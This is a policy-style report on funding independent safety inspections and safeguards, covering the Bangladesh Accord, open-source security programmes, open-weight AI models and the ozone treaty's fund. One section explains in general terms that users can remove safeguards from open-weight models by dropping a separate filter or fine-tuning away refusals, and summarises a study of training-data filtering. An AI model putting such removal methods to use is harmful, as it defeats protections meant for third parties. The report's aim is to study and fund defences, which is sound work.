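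A regulator could instead collect money into a fund and pay auditors from it. This option is closest to the Gujarat experiment, but the experiment's random assignment of auditors would be hard to copy. Gujarat's many factories needed the same few measurements, whereas AI evaluators specialise. Apollo concentrates on deception, Transluce on examining models from the inside, and another nonprofit, SecureBio, on biological risks. If only two organisations can do a particular assessment, a company will soon know how strict each one is. A regulator could still choose the auditor and set the fee, provided the law also gave the auditor a right of entry.

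An industry levy of 0.1% on developers' revenue would raise $100 million a year if their combined revenue were $100 billion. That is somewhat more than the UK institute's budget. If payment were compulsory, no developer could punish an evaluator by withholding its share. Brundage and colleagues envisage that either an industry body or an independent one might run the scheme. The choice would matter a lot, because an industry body could favour evaluators that its members found easy to work with.

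Business customers have a different kind of power, because they can refuse to buy. Brundage and colleagues have in mind companies that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work. A hospital group that depends on a model has good reason to pay for an honest assessment, and the developer has good reason to admit an auditor if it would otherwise lose the contract. But an assessment funded by one customer would benefit all the others, so each may wait for someone else to go first. Customers could share the cost, or a large one such as a government could require an audit before it buys. They would still care most about faults that affect their own use, and might care little about how the developer uses an unreleased model internally.

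## Bangladesh garment factories: buyers pay for inspections, owners for repairs

In 2013, Western clothing brands that shared suppliers in Bangladesh signed a joint contract instead of each waiting for another to pay for safety checks. They split the cost of inspecting factories they did not own, left the owners responsible for repairs, and promised to stop buying from any factory that refused.

The contract followed the collapse of Rana Plaza on 24 April 2013, which killed 1,138 workers. The building, near Dhaka, housed five garment factories. According to Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2020), nearly all the brands that bought from those factories already had safety standards, and used their own staff and outside firms to check that the standards were met. But according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, an advocacy group for garment workers,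 the brands controlled this monitoring, published little of it and excluded unions from it. Gap had helped to draft a stricter agreement in 2011 but then refused to sign it. In October 2012 it announced its own programme, which did not commit it to paying prices that would make repairs affordable.

Three weeks after the collapse, brands negotiated the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. It began with 43 brands, according to IndustriALL's *Thirteen years on* (2026), and had 220 by July 2015.

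### What the brands signed

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was a five-year contract. Each brand contributed to the cost of inspections and training in proportion to the volume of clothing it bought from factories in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. If the programme cost $10 million a year, a brand with 3% of the combined volume would pay $300,000. A brand with 10% would pay $500,000 instead of $1 million because of the cap, and the other brands would have to make up the difference.

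A committee of three union representatives, three company representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization hired the chief inspector. It could not interfere with the timing of inspections or the publication of reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. This meant that neither a factory nor a single brand could shop around for a more lenient inspector. The brands' other main duties were:

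- **Publication.** The inspector sent each report to the factory, the brands and workers' representatives within two weeks, and published it within six.
- **Repairs.** Brands had to make their suppliers carry out repairs on a fixed timetable, and keep paying workers for up to six months if a factory closed for the work.
- **Affordability.** Brands had to negotiate terms with their main suppliers that made repairs "financially feasible". They could also lend money, invest jointly or pay for the work directly.
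- **Continued orders.** For the first two years, brands had to order at least as much as before from their main suppliers, provided the business was commercially viable and the factory complied.
- **Cutting off factories.** If a supplier refused to take part, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying.
- **Arbitration.** A union could take a complaint against a brand to the committee and then to binding arbitration. Courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

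Factory owners were not parties to the contract. They had to pay for any repairs the brands did not fund, but only a union or another signatory could take a brand to arbitration for failing to make the repairs affordable.

### Why owners let the inspectors in

The inspectors were not government officials. Owners let them in because any owner who refused would lose the business of every brand that had signed. By September 2026, 300 brands had signed, and they were buying about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan, according to the International Accord (2026), the organisation that now oversees the programme.

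Suppose a factory sells $10 million of clothes a year to brands in the Accord and keeps 5% of that, or $500,000, as profit. If the inspector demands $300,000 of repairs, paying for them costs the owner less than losing a year of orders. If those brands buy only $1 million of clothes a year, the profit at stake is $50,000 a year. It would then take six years of that profit to cover the repairs, and the owner might prefer to sell to other buyers.

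The programme warns a factory twice before barring it from selling to member brands. All the brands must then move their production elsewhere, usually within six months. The International Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2024) lists 448 factories that came off the warning list after correcting their breaches, and 241 that were barred. A barred factory can still sell to other buyers, so its workers may be no safer than before.

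Grants seem to have worked less well at factories without orders from member brands. The programme also ran a repair fund, which committed $1.4 million to 21 factories, or about $67,000 each. By September 2024, eleven had finished the work and one was still going. The other nine broke their agreements and forfeited the unpaid part of their grants. None of those nine had a member brand buying from it. This is weak evidence that orders made the difference, because some of the eleven successful factories may have had no such buyer either, and a factory that has lost its customers may have run out of cash. But the nine failures do show that holding back part of a grant doesn't guarantee that the work gets done.

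Businesses that buy AI could sign a similar contract, but their threat to buy elsewhere would be harder to carry out. A clothing brand could move its orders among more than 1,600 factories in the programme, while a company that wants one of the most capable models has only a handful of developers to choose from. The brands also made their threat together, which strengthened it because an owner could replace one lost customer much more easily than two hundred.

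### What got repaired

Inspectors found many hazards quickly, but owners took years to fix them. By January 2018 inspectors had visited more than 1,800 factories and identified over 118,500 fire, electrical and structural hazards. The table shows progress in fixing the hazards inspectors found on their first visit to each factory.

| Date | Share repaired | Factories that had finished |
|---|---|---|
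| February 2016 | Just over 50% | – |
| May 2017 | 77% | – |
| November 2017 | 81% | 107 |
| March 2022 | 92% | 401 |
| September 2024 | 87% | 572 |

The early figures come from the Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2016), its 2017 successor and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*. The 2022 figures come from the International Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2022). The first three rates include repairs that owners reported but inspectors had not yet checked.

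The programme kept adding factories, and new ones start with most of their repairs still to do, so the fall after 2022 does not mean that safe factories became dangerous again. By September 2024, factories first inspected that year had fixed 41% of their hazards, compared with 98% for those first inspected in 2014.

Even so, fewer than half of the 2014 group, 352 of 755 factories, had completed every repair from their first inspection. The programme had barred 144, and the remaining 259 were still working through repairs a decade later, although the original contract was meant to last five years.

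The unfinished repairs tended to be expensive ones. Inspectors had found gates that could lock workers in at 1,015 factories, and all but five of those factories had fixed them. Only 526 of the 1,565 factories that needed a fire alarm system (34%) had one that inspectors had verified as working. For sprinklers and other fire suppression systems, the share was 28%. The International Accord blames the high cost of these systems and the difficulty of installing them. A factory can therefore have completed nearly all of its repairs by number and still have no working alarm.

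The most recent figures use a new method, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) counts 156,325 hazards, including those found on later visits, at the 1,773 factories the programme covered at the end of June 2026. Inspectors had confirmed repairs to 81% of the hazards, and owners had reported another 7% as ready for checking. The council, which now carries out the inspections, has also begun to inspect boilers. Of 641 boilers with critical defects, owners had repaired 51%, shut down 36% until they could repair them, and scrapped or permanently shut down the other 13%.

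All these numbers come from the programme itself, and they count repairs, not deaths or injuries prevented. They also don't show how the repairs affected wages or employment, or what would have happened without the Accord. The disaster put pressure on owners and the government too, and some factories would presumably have removed locks and fixed wiring anyway. By September 2024, 297 inspected factories had closed, and it is unclear how many closed because of the cost of repairs.

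### Who paid for the repairs

Owners complained that they had to pay to make factories safe while buyers kept prices low. The contract partly supports this complaint. It set a formula for each brand's share of inspection costs, but for repairs it required only negotiation. It also kept secret which brands bought from which factories and how much they ordered, so outsiders could not check whether a brand was paying enough.

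The problem was worse when brands shared a factory. Suppose a $300,000 sprinkler system lasts five years in a factory that makes 3 million shirts a year for five brands. An extra 2 cents a shirt would pay for it. If only one brand pays the extra, and it buys a fifth of the shirts, the owner recovers $60,000 and the other four brands get a safer supplier without contributing. Tsoy's AI customers, who negotiate separately with one model provider, would have the same problem. The Accord solved it for inspections by making all the brands contribute, but mostly left repairs to separate negotiations. It assigned each factory a lead brand to deal with the owner on behalf of the others, which reduced the number of meetings but did not divide the repair costs among the brands.

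One reply to the owners is that a safe building is part of the cost of running a factory, and that they keep the improved building. Another is that buyers had promised them continued orders in the contract, so they could earn the money back. But that promise lasted only two years, and many repairs took much longer. The programme arranged for the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank, to provide loans for repairs, but owners still have to repay those. The programme began giving direct financial support only in 2017, as the original contract entered its last year, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

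Owners could also ask the brands for help. By September 2024, 195 of the factories then in the programme had done so. The programme had resolved 78 of these requests, though not necessarily with money from a brand, and dismissed 71. Another 44 had lapsed because the factory had closed, moved or been barred, and two were pending.

In 2016, the unions brought arbitration cases against two brands, arguing that the brands had not made their suppliers meet repair deadlines or ensured that the suppliers could afford the work. According to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018), none of one brand's known suppliers had finished their repairs when the unions filed the case. Over the following year, one supplier's completed repairs rose from about 50% to more than 90%, while many others stayed near 50%.

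Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018. One agreed to pay $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories, or roughly $13,000 per factory, which would cover only a small part of the cost of a sprinkler system. It also agreed to pay $300,000 to a fund for the unions' work on supply chains. Together, the two payments were nearly as much as the maximum contribution to the inspection programme over five years, $2.5 million. UNI Global Union's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases—resulting in millions-of-dollars in settlements—officially closed* (2018) puts the two brands' payments towards repairs at more than $2.3 million in total.

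The settlements showed that unions could make a brand pay, but they left the meaning of "financially feasible" unclear. The tribunal had ruled only that it could hear the cases, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). It also ordered that the brands' names stay confidential, which protected them from customers who might have objected. The unions relied on a law firm that worked for free, and a third party's right to enforce a contract is worth less if that party can't afford a lawyer.

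### The rival Alliance

Walmart and other retailers, mostly North American, did not join the Accord. In July 2013 they set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a five-year programme whose 28 members bought from more than 700 factories. Like the Accord, the Alliance described its commitments as binding and relied on its members' purchase orders to make owners cooperate.

The two programmes differed mainly in who could hold the buyers to their promises. The Alliance was an agreement among companies, and unions were not parties to it, so they had no equivalent of the arbitration cases that produced the 2018 settlement. An owner who refused repairs could lose orders under either programme, but a retailer that refused to help pay for them faced less risk under the Alliance.

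Comparing repair rates would not show which contract worked better, because brands chose which one to join. Those willing to accept arbitration may already have been more willing to spend on safety.

### The agreement since 2018

In 2018 more than 190 brands signed a second Accord, which committed them to handing the inspections over to a Bangladeshi organisation. The RMG Sustainability Council took over the programme's local staff and operations in June 2020. Brands, unions and factory owners govern the council jointly. The owners were not on the original committee, and IndustriALL says their legal challenges had threatened the Accord's ability to operate in Bangladesh.

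The change gave representatives of the inspected factories a third of the seats on the inspector's board. That might make owners more cooperative, but it also gives them a say over the people who check their buildings. In 2021, when the brands' contract was about to expire, union leader Babul Akter told Eastern Eye that "without a legally binding agreement, no factory is safe". The owners' association said it cared most about finding terms that every brand would sign.

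Brands and unions agreed on a new binding contract that year, the International Accord, and renewed it in November 2023 with a separate Bangladesh Safety Agreement. They extended the model to Pakistan in 2023, but the programme has no power over brands that won't sign. When the Pakistan agreement came up for renewal in January 2026, more than 100 brands signed again, but four, including Hugo Boss and LPP, said they did not intend to, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026).

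The programme also has no power over factories that sell only to non-member brands. In 2025 a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in Mirpur, a district of Dhaka, killed at least 16 people trapped by locked exits. The International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026) says that, as far as the programme knew, no member brand bought from either business. Factories in the programme have almost eliminated some hazards, including locked exits.

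The Bangladesh Safety Agreement expires on 31 December 2026. Brands and unions were preparing to negotiate its renewal in April, but the International Accord had not announced a new agreement by 5 December. Its page on fees for 2027 is marked "Subject to BSA Renewal".

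## Open-source software and open AI models

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use and change for free. Many widely used open-source programs bring in no money, and the people who run them, called maintainers, are often volunteers, even when companies worth billions rely on their work. Outside money is less likely to displace existing security spending at these projects than at a frontier AI company, because many projects have no security budget to cut.

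### After Heartbleed

In April 2014 security researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that much of the web used to encrypt its traffic. It let attackers read fragments of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

Later that month the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen technology companies each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code. In 2020 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), also part of the Linux Foundation, took over its work.

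Important software still depends on volunteers. In October 2026, many websites went down in an incident involving PHP, a programming language that powers nearly 70% of sites. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, Quintin (2026) points out that a few people maintain PHP in their free time and argues that companies should contribute money and staff.

Four of today's main programmes are:

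| Programme | Who pays | What it buys | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-Omega | Microsoft, Google, Amazon and, since 2026, other AI companies | Security staff, audits, safer download sites for code | Over $7 million in 2025 |
| Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) | Ten funders in 2025 | Audits | 24 published audits in 2025 |
| Sovereign Tech Agency | German government | Maintenance work, audits, rewards for finding and fixing flaws | €17 million budget in 2024 |
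| GitHub Secure Open Source Fund | Companies, venture funds and a foundation | Training, plus $10,000 per project | More than $500,000 in its fourth session |

Alpha-Omega is an OpenSSF project that began in February 2022, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* reports that the project spent about half its money in 2025, over $3.5 million, on security engineers at large open-source foundations. It spent another $1.25 million on more than 60 audits, at roughly $20,000 each. Staff engineers can fix the problems an audit finds, while auditors usually only report them.

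OSTIF arranges audits for other funders. Its 24 audits in 2025 produced 231 findings with security impact, about ten per audit, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Unlike evaluators at frontier AI companies, the auditors don't need the owner's permission to read the code, and the project they audit doesn't pay them, so they have less reason to flatter it.

### How two funders pay

The Sovereign Tech Agency began in October 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund. Its staff look for important projects themselves and also take applications, and the agency has since brought outside experts into the selection. Sovereign Tech Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out what happens next:

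1. Programme managers and maintainers agree on the work and its milestones, and write them into a contract. This can take up to two months.
2. The maintainers do part of the work and send an invoice with a progress report, which can be as simple as an email with links to the changed code.
3. The agency approves the report and pays within about 30 days.
4. At the end, the maintainers write a final report on what the money achieved.

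Contracts start at €50,000 and have reached €1 million, according to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website on public-sector technology. It lists an earlier total of €24.6 million for more than 60 projects, an average of about €400,000. If a €300,000 contract has three equal milestones and the maintainers quit after the first, the agency has spent €100,000 and received a third of the work. Maintainers carry more of the risk than they would under a grant paid in advance, because they are paid only after doing the work.

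The GitHub fund is open to more projects and pays each one much less. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, runs the website where many open-source projects keep their code. The fund's backers include American Express, Shopify, Stripe and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Secure Open Source Fund*. Any current maintainer of a project with a valid open-source licence can apply if GitHub can send payments to their region. Selected maintainers spend five to ten hours a week for three weeks on training and security work. GitHub pays each project $10,000, with $6,000 paid during the programme, $2,000 at a check-in after six months and $2,000 after a year.

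GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports that the first three sessions covered 138 projects and 219 maintainers, and that 99% of the projects in the third finished with GitHub's core security features switched on. That percentage is easy to verify, but it measures the use of GitHub's own tools and is weak evidence of how many flaws remain. The fourth session covered another 50 projects, and GitHub describes its funding as tied to verified security improvements.

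Neither funder decides what goes into the software. Maintainers choose which changes to merge into the official version, and Cochran (2026), writing for GitHub, treats their judgement as essential to deciding what ships. A funder who disagrees can legally copy the code and publish a corrected version, but then has to persuade everyone to switch. Usually the most a funder can do is withhold the next payment, and a volunteer with another job may not care much about losing $2,000.

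Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency also runs a programme that pays for repairing flaws separately from finding them. According to its *Sovereign Tech Resilience FAQ*, a project decides which parts of its code outsiders should examine. Someone who finds a flaw there receives a bounty, and the project receives a "fix bounty" once it has repaired the flaw. In theory, a maintainer could plant a flaw for a friend to report and share both payments. But a programme that rewards only the finder gives maintainers more work and no money, which has become a serious problem since AI made flaws much easier to find.

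### More flaws than maintainers can fix

AI companies are now major funders of open-source security. In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave a total of $12.5 million, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Alpha-Omega wants to help at least 10,000 critical projects use AI security tools before attackers can get the same capabilities. If all the money went to those projects, they would receive at most $1,250 each on average, enough for some help with a tool but far too little to employ someone.

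Anthropic has committed $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects. It has also promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. The credits are for a wider group that includes Apple and JPMorgan Chase. Maintainers can use them to find flaws and draft repairs, but not to cover living expenses.

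By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Human reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 deserved the high or critical rating. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%.

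The 14% figure is low partly because many reports were only a few weeks old and projects sometimes repair flaws without announcing it. But some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Companies using a related Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster largely because they were repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually have to go through volunteers.

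The security company Trail of Bits has a similar backlog. Of the 2,036 potential bugs it has reported in 70 codebases, maintainers have merged fixes for 466, or 23%. Another 213 have a proposed fix waiting for approval. The rest have neither, though reviewers closed some of those reports, for instance because there was nothing to repair.

Assessing a report of a security flaw often takes longer than repairing the flaw. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a tool for transferring data that has billions of installations. In early 2026 he stopped paying for reports of flaws because so many were AI fabrications, including descriptions of functions that did not exist. The reports have since become much better, which has created a different problem. Stenberg (2026) notes in the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, that they are easy to generate and rarely include a fix. Many describe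 ordinary bugs that no attacker could exploit. A maintainer may need hours or days to work out whether a report describes a security flaw or an ordinary bug, but repairing a confirmed flaw is usually quick.

OpenSSL's security inbox has grown from about nine messages a month to roughly 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). If each message took half a day to assess, assessment alone would occupy nearly two people full-time, about as many developers as the Core Infrastructure Initiative paid for in 2014. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern in a Linux Foundation survey.

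Paying more people to search for flaws can make things worse. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, complained in May 2026 that the project's private security mailing list was "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. If a second funder pays for another search with those tools, the number of emails may double with few new findings among them.

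Some funders now pay to have AI bug reports sorted before maintainers see them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which staff turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six projects. Anthropic is working with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers process reports, and the US government announced a clearinghouse for them in July. Poireault counts at least five industry projects and coalitions that began within about two months of one another.

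A funder could also pay for repairs in the same contract as the audit. For example, a $20,000 audit might find ten flaws. If assessing and repairing each one takes three days of a developer's time at $800 a day, the follow-up costs $24,000, more than the audit. A funder with $44,000 would do better to pay for one audit and its repairs than for two audits with no repairs.

### Why users can remove safeguards from open models

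Open-source funders have begun to check AI software too. In late 2024 Alpha-Omega, OSTIF and the security company Ada Logics gave 25 popular open-source AI projects a security health check. Finding security holes in AI software is much like finding them in any other software, but it is harder to fund a safeguard that stops an AI model from helping someone cause harm.

Most people want a security patch because it protects them, but a safeguard against misuse protects other people from the user, so a malicious user will want to remove it. Users can often do this with an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, and anyone can download and alter them.

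If an open model's safeguard is a separate program that checks questions and answers, a user can run the model without it. If the developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, a user can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a set of examples. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can undo current safeguards of this kind in minutes. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a weak safeguard or ban a customer, but the developer of an open model can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

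### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but does not remove it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers could keep that knowledge out of a model from the start. EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory that releases open models, collaborated on the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

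The researchers built a two-stage filter for training text. The first stage let through any document with fewer than two terms common in papers on risky areas of biology, about 90% of the total. In the second stage, a small AI model read the remaining documents and decided which to remove. They then trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on filtered text and one on the unfiltered text. They kept the models' design and the amount of training the same, so they could attribute differences in the results to the filter.

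One test used relatively harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models scored close to random guessing when they had to judge each answer separately, and somewhat better on multiple-choice questions. The best version showed no noticeable loss of ability in other subjects. A stricter version, which used only the list of terms, did slightly worse on general knowledge.

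The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models improved but still scored well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after training failed much sooner, and some failed even when the extra text had nothing to do with biology. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that resistance improved more than tenfold.

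This would still not stop a well-resourced attacker. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $140 at an illustrative price of $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to obtain than the chips, since the dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. They also found that a filtered model could use dangerous information included in a question. A different safeguard helped with that weakness, but nothing they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

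O'Brien has since become more pessimistic, and worries in a forum post from autumn 2026 that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" and that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution (O'Brien 2026). O'Brien played down the danger in 2025 partly because chatbots then offered little to an attacker who already had the relevant information. AI agents have weakened that argument because they can also help people who already know what they are doing. O'Brien now wants developers of open models to invest in methods that stop a model from learning dangerous material later or reasoning about it, and thinks this needs new science more than wider use of known techniques.

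One reader, who had seen little about filtering from open-model developers, asked which companies were relying on it. O'Brien cited Moonshot, a Chinese company that advertised reduced hacking ability in a new model, on evidence O'Brien considers weak. Another reader had objected to the original study, arguing that a capable enough model might work out the missing knowledge from general science. The 2025 models were too small to settle that question, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that these models were less capable than other open models of similar size.

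A funder therefore has to choose between getting developers to use filters now and paying for research into something stronger. Filtering deserves some money even if O'Brien's newer view is right, because it is cheap to run and makes attacks harder for people with few resources. The second stage used less than 1% of the computing power that training did, which would be under $100,000 for a developer spending $10 million on computing power. The share should be smaller for larger models, because the computing power needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while that needed for training also rises with model size.

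At that price, computing costs probably don't stop a large developer from filtering. It may fear losing useful knowledge of biology, or may not want to spend its engineers' time. A funder also has to reach an agreement before training begins, because filtering the text later doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it.

### Paying developers or hoping they adopt

There are few public examples of an outsider paying the developer of an open model to build in a safeguard. The 2025 study comes closest. EleutherAI trained the models itself, using chips donated by the cloud company CoreWeave to develop the filters. A fellowship programme in Cambridge partly supported O'Brien, and the tampering tests ran on Isambard, a British research computing cluster. The UK AI Security Institute contributed staff. But EleutherAI made these models for research and didn't try to match the best open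 models of their size, so the case doesn't show that outside money can persuade a developer to change a product it wants people to use.

Funders more often pay someone else to build a safeguard and hope that developers will adopt it. Developers can choose whether to use EleutherAI's published filtering code. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the study, says that some companies report filtering their data but none describe their methods or measure the effect precisely. It attributes their secrecy to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. A funder would therefore have trouble finding out whether its research changed anything.

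The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters, has built a screening method for AI tools that design proteins. Scientists use these tools to create proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body, for example to develop medicines. NTI's method checks the target before the tool produces a design, and flags the target if attaching to it could be harmful. The method considers both what the target protein does and how closely its sequence matches that of a known protein. Screening finished designs is harder because an AI tool may produce a protein unlike anything in nature.

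Yassif, Teran and Palmer, in *AI Can Design New Proteins. It's Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails*, call this a "very early version" and say that both the method and its list of targets need more work. They don't name any developer that has adopted it. They also say that biological AI models, especially the openly available ones, have almost none of the safeguards that the largest AI companies use.

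Academic developers often have little money for work that won't lead to a scientific paper. Even if a tool is free, they may need staff time to install it, keep it running and answer complaints from researchers whose legitimate requests it blocks. If a university team needed six weeks to install NTI's method and then half a day a week to maintain it, a grant to the team could cover that time, but a grant to the tool's creators would not.

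The screen offers little protection when users can download the design tool and delete the screening step. It would be more effective on a website where the developer runs the tool and users only submit requests. In *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, Carter and Wheeler propose a shared platform that gives legitimate developers computing resources and makes collaboration easier, while limiting who can use the tools. A funder who paid for such a platform would offer academics something they want in return for accepting safeguards. The platform would do less about tools that people can already download. Carter and Wheeler also suggest leaving data on viruses and toxins out of training, which would be harder for users to reverse.

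Coefficient Giving, which funded OpenAI in 2017 as Open Philanthropy, expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026. Its *Request for Proposals*, which closed on 11 May, covered AI safeguards as well as protective equipment, air disinfection and policy. It invited projects to build safeguards, have experts try to break them, and improve the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. Companies could apply, so a developer could have asked for money to protect its own model, but none of the example projects involved paying a developer to install and maintain a safeguard.

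The foundation especially encouraged applicants who would judge their success by a concrete real-world result. For a safeguard project, that could be the number of developers using it a year later. A funder could hold back part of the grant until a named developer had installed the safeguard, but the builder would then risk losing that money because of a refusal it can't control. Splitting the money between the builder and the developer would give both a reason to get the safeguard installed.

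AI developers sometimes fund the organisations that design safeguards. OpenAI chose NTI as one of 14 recipients of grants totalling $1 million, and each could also receive up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*. NTI's project concerns sharing information about biological risks across borders, not the protein-design screen. It may help NTI reach the people who build OpenAI's models, but it won't help NTI reach a university laboratory that has already posted its model online.

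## The ozone treaty's fund and the HFC-23 payments

A funder that wants a factory or an AI developer to install a safeguard has to decide how much to offer. Environmental negotiators have tried two approaches. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, richer countries pay factories in poorer ones the extra cost of giving up those chemicals. Some plants in the same industry instead earned the market price of carbon for destroying a waste gas, through a United Nations carbon market called the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). They earned many times what the work cost them.

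The Montreal Protocol covers CFCs and several related chemicals. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Richer countries had stopped using nearly all CFCs by 1996. Poorer countries got more time and, from 1991, money from the treaty's Multilateral Fund. China and India would not join the treaty without the money.

According to the Multilateral Fund, seven richer and seven poorer countries sit on its Executive Committee, so the donors have no majority. Every three years an expert panel estimates what poorer countries will need to meet their obligations, and the treaty's members agree on a budget. The budget has grown from $160 million for 1991–1993 to $965 million for 2024–2026. The members were due to negotiate the next one in November 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026).

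### How the Fund calculates a payment

The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", which UNEP's *Investing in developing countries* defines as the difference in cost between the status quo and compliance with the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* sets out what a factory can claim for, including new equipment, patents, retraining, research to adapt a technology to local conditions, and higher running costs. The Fund has to choose the most cost-effective option, avoid counting any cost twice, and take savings into account. It covers running costs only for a transition period.

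Suppose a factory uses 40 tonnes of CFCs a year to make refrigerators, and the Fund agrees to a two-year transition. With made-up figures, the calculation might look like this:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment and installation | $500,000 |
| Redesign and retraining | $60,000 |
| Dearer substitute chemical, $90,000 a year for two years | $180,000 |
| Savings from less wasted chemical, $20,000 a year for two years | −$40,000 |
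| **Incremental cost** | **$700,000** |

From the third year on, the owner or the customers pay the extra $70,000 a year. If the substitute were cheaper than CFCs, the savings would reduce the grant.

Owners can exaggerate these costs, so it matters who has to agree to them. An implementing agency, such as the World Bank, submits the proposal. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the Executive Committee decided at its twentieth meeting not to consider a project until the agency and the Fund's own staff had agreed on the equipment and operating costs. The Fund's staff are the more important check, because the agency, like the owner, may want the project to go ahead.

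### Limits on claims

The Fund compensates owners for shutting down production early, so an owner might build a new CFC plant to collect money for closing it. The Ozone Secretariat's list provides for cut-off dates for this compensation. A plant that opens after the date gets nothing, so owners have no reason to build one for the grant.

The Fund also uses cost-effectiveness thresholds, which limit what it pays for each kilogram of chemical a factory gives up. The refrigerator factory's conversion costs $17.50 a kilogram. If the limit for such factories were $15, the Fund would pay $600,000 and the owner would have to cover the other $100,000. The thresholds keep the Fund from spending its money on a few expensive conversions when it could eliminate more CFCs elsewhere. An owner who can't negotiate a higher grant also has a reason to look for cheaper equipment.

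Some of the Fund's payments depend on performance. For the refrigerator factory, the Fund might hold back $200,000 until an inspector confirmed that the factory had stopped using CFCs.

A factory can sometimes receive money for more than one conversion. Many manufacturers replaced ozone-destroying chemicals with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. The treaty's members agreed in the 2016 Kigali Amendment to cut HFCs too. According to the Ozone Secretariat, firms that had switched to HFCs can now get funding to switch again, on the same terms as firms converting for the first time. A funder of AI safeguards could similarly have to pay again if attackers find a way around the first safeguard it funds.

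### What the Fund achieved

By the end of 2025 the Fund had approved $4.49 billion and paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Since 1991, poorer countries have phased out 510,094 tonnes of ozone-destroying chemicals, weighted by how much damage each chemical does. The approved funding comes to about $8.80 per weighted kilogram, although some of it went to training, government ozone offices and work on HFCs. The Fund has approved 10,584 projects, 86% of them now complete, in 144 countries. Those countries no longer use CFCs.

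It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without the Fund. According to CSRwire, the treaty required poorer countries to cut their CFC use by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010. It also restricts trade in these chemicals with countries that haven't joined. A member government therefore had to make its factories change, whether or not a particular factory got a grant.

But some of the largest countries accepted these obligations only because richer countries had promised to pay. The money's main effect may have been to get them to join. If China and India had stayed out, they could have kept expanding their production with no legal limit, and paying individual factories to convert would have had much less effect.

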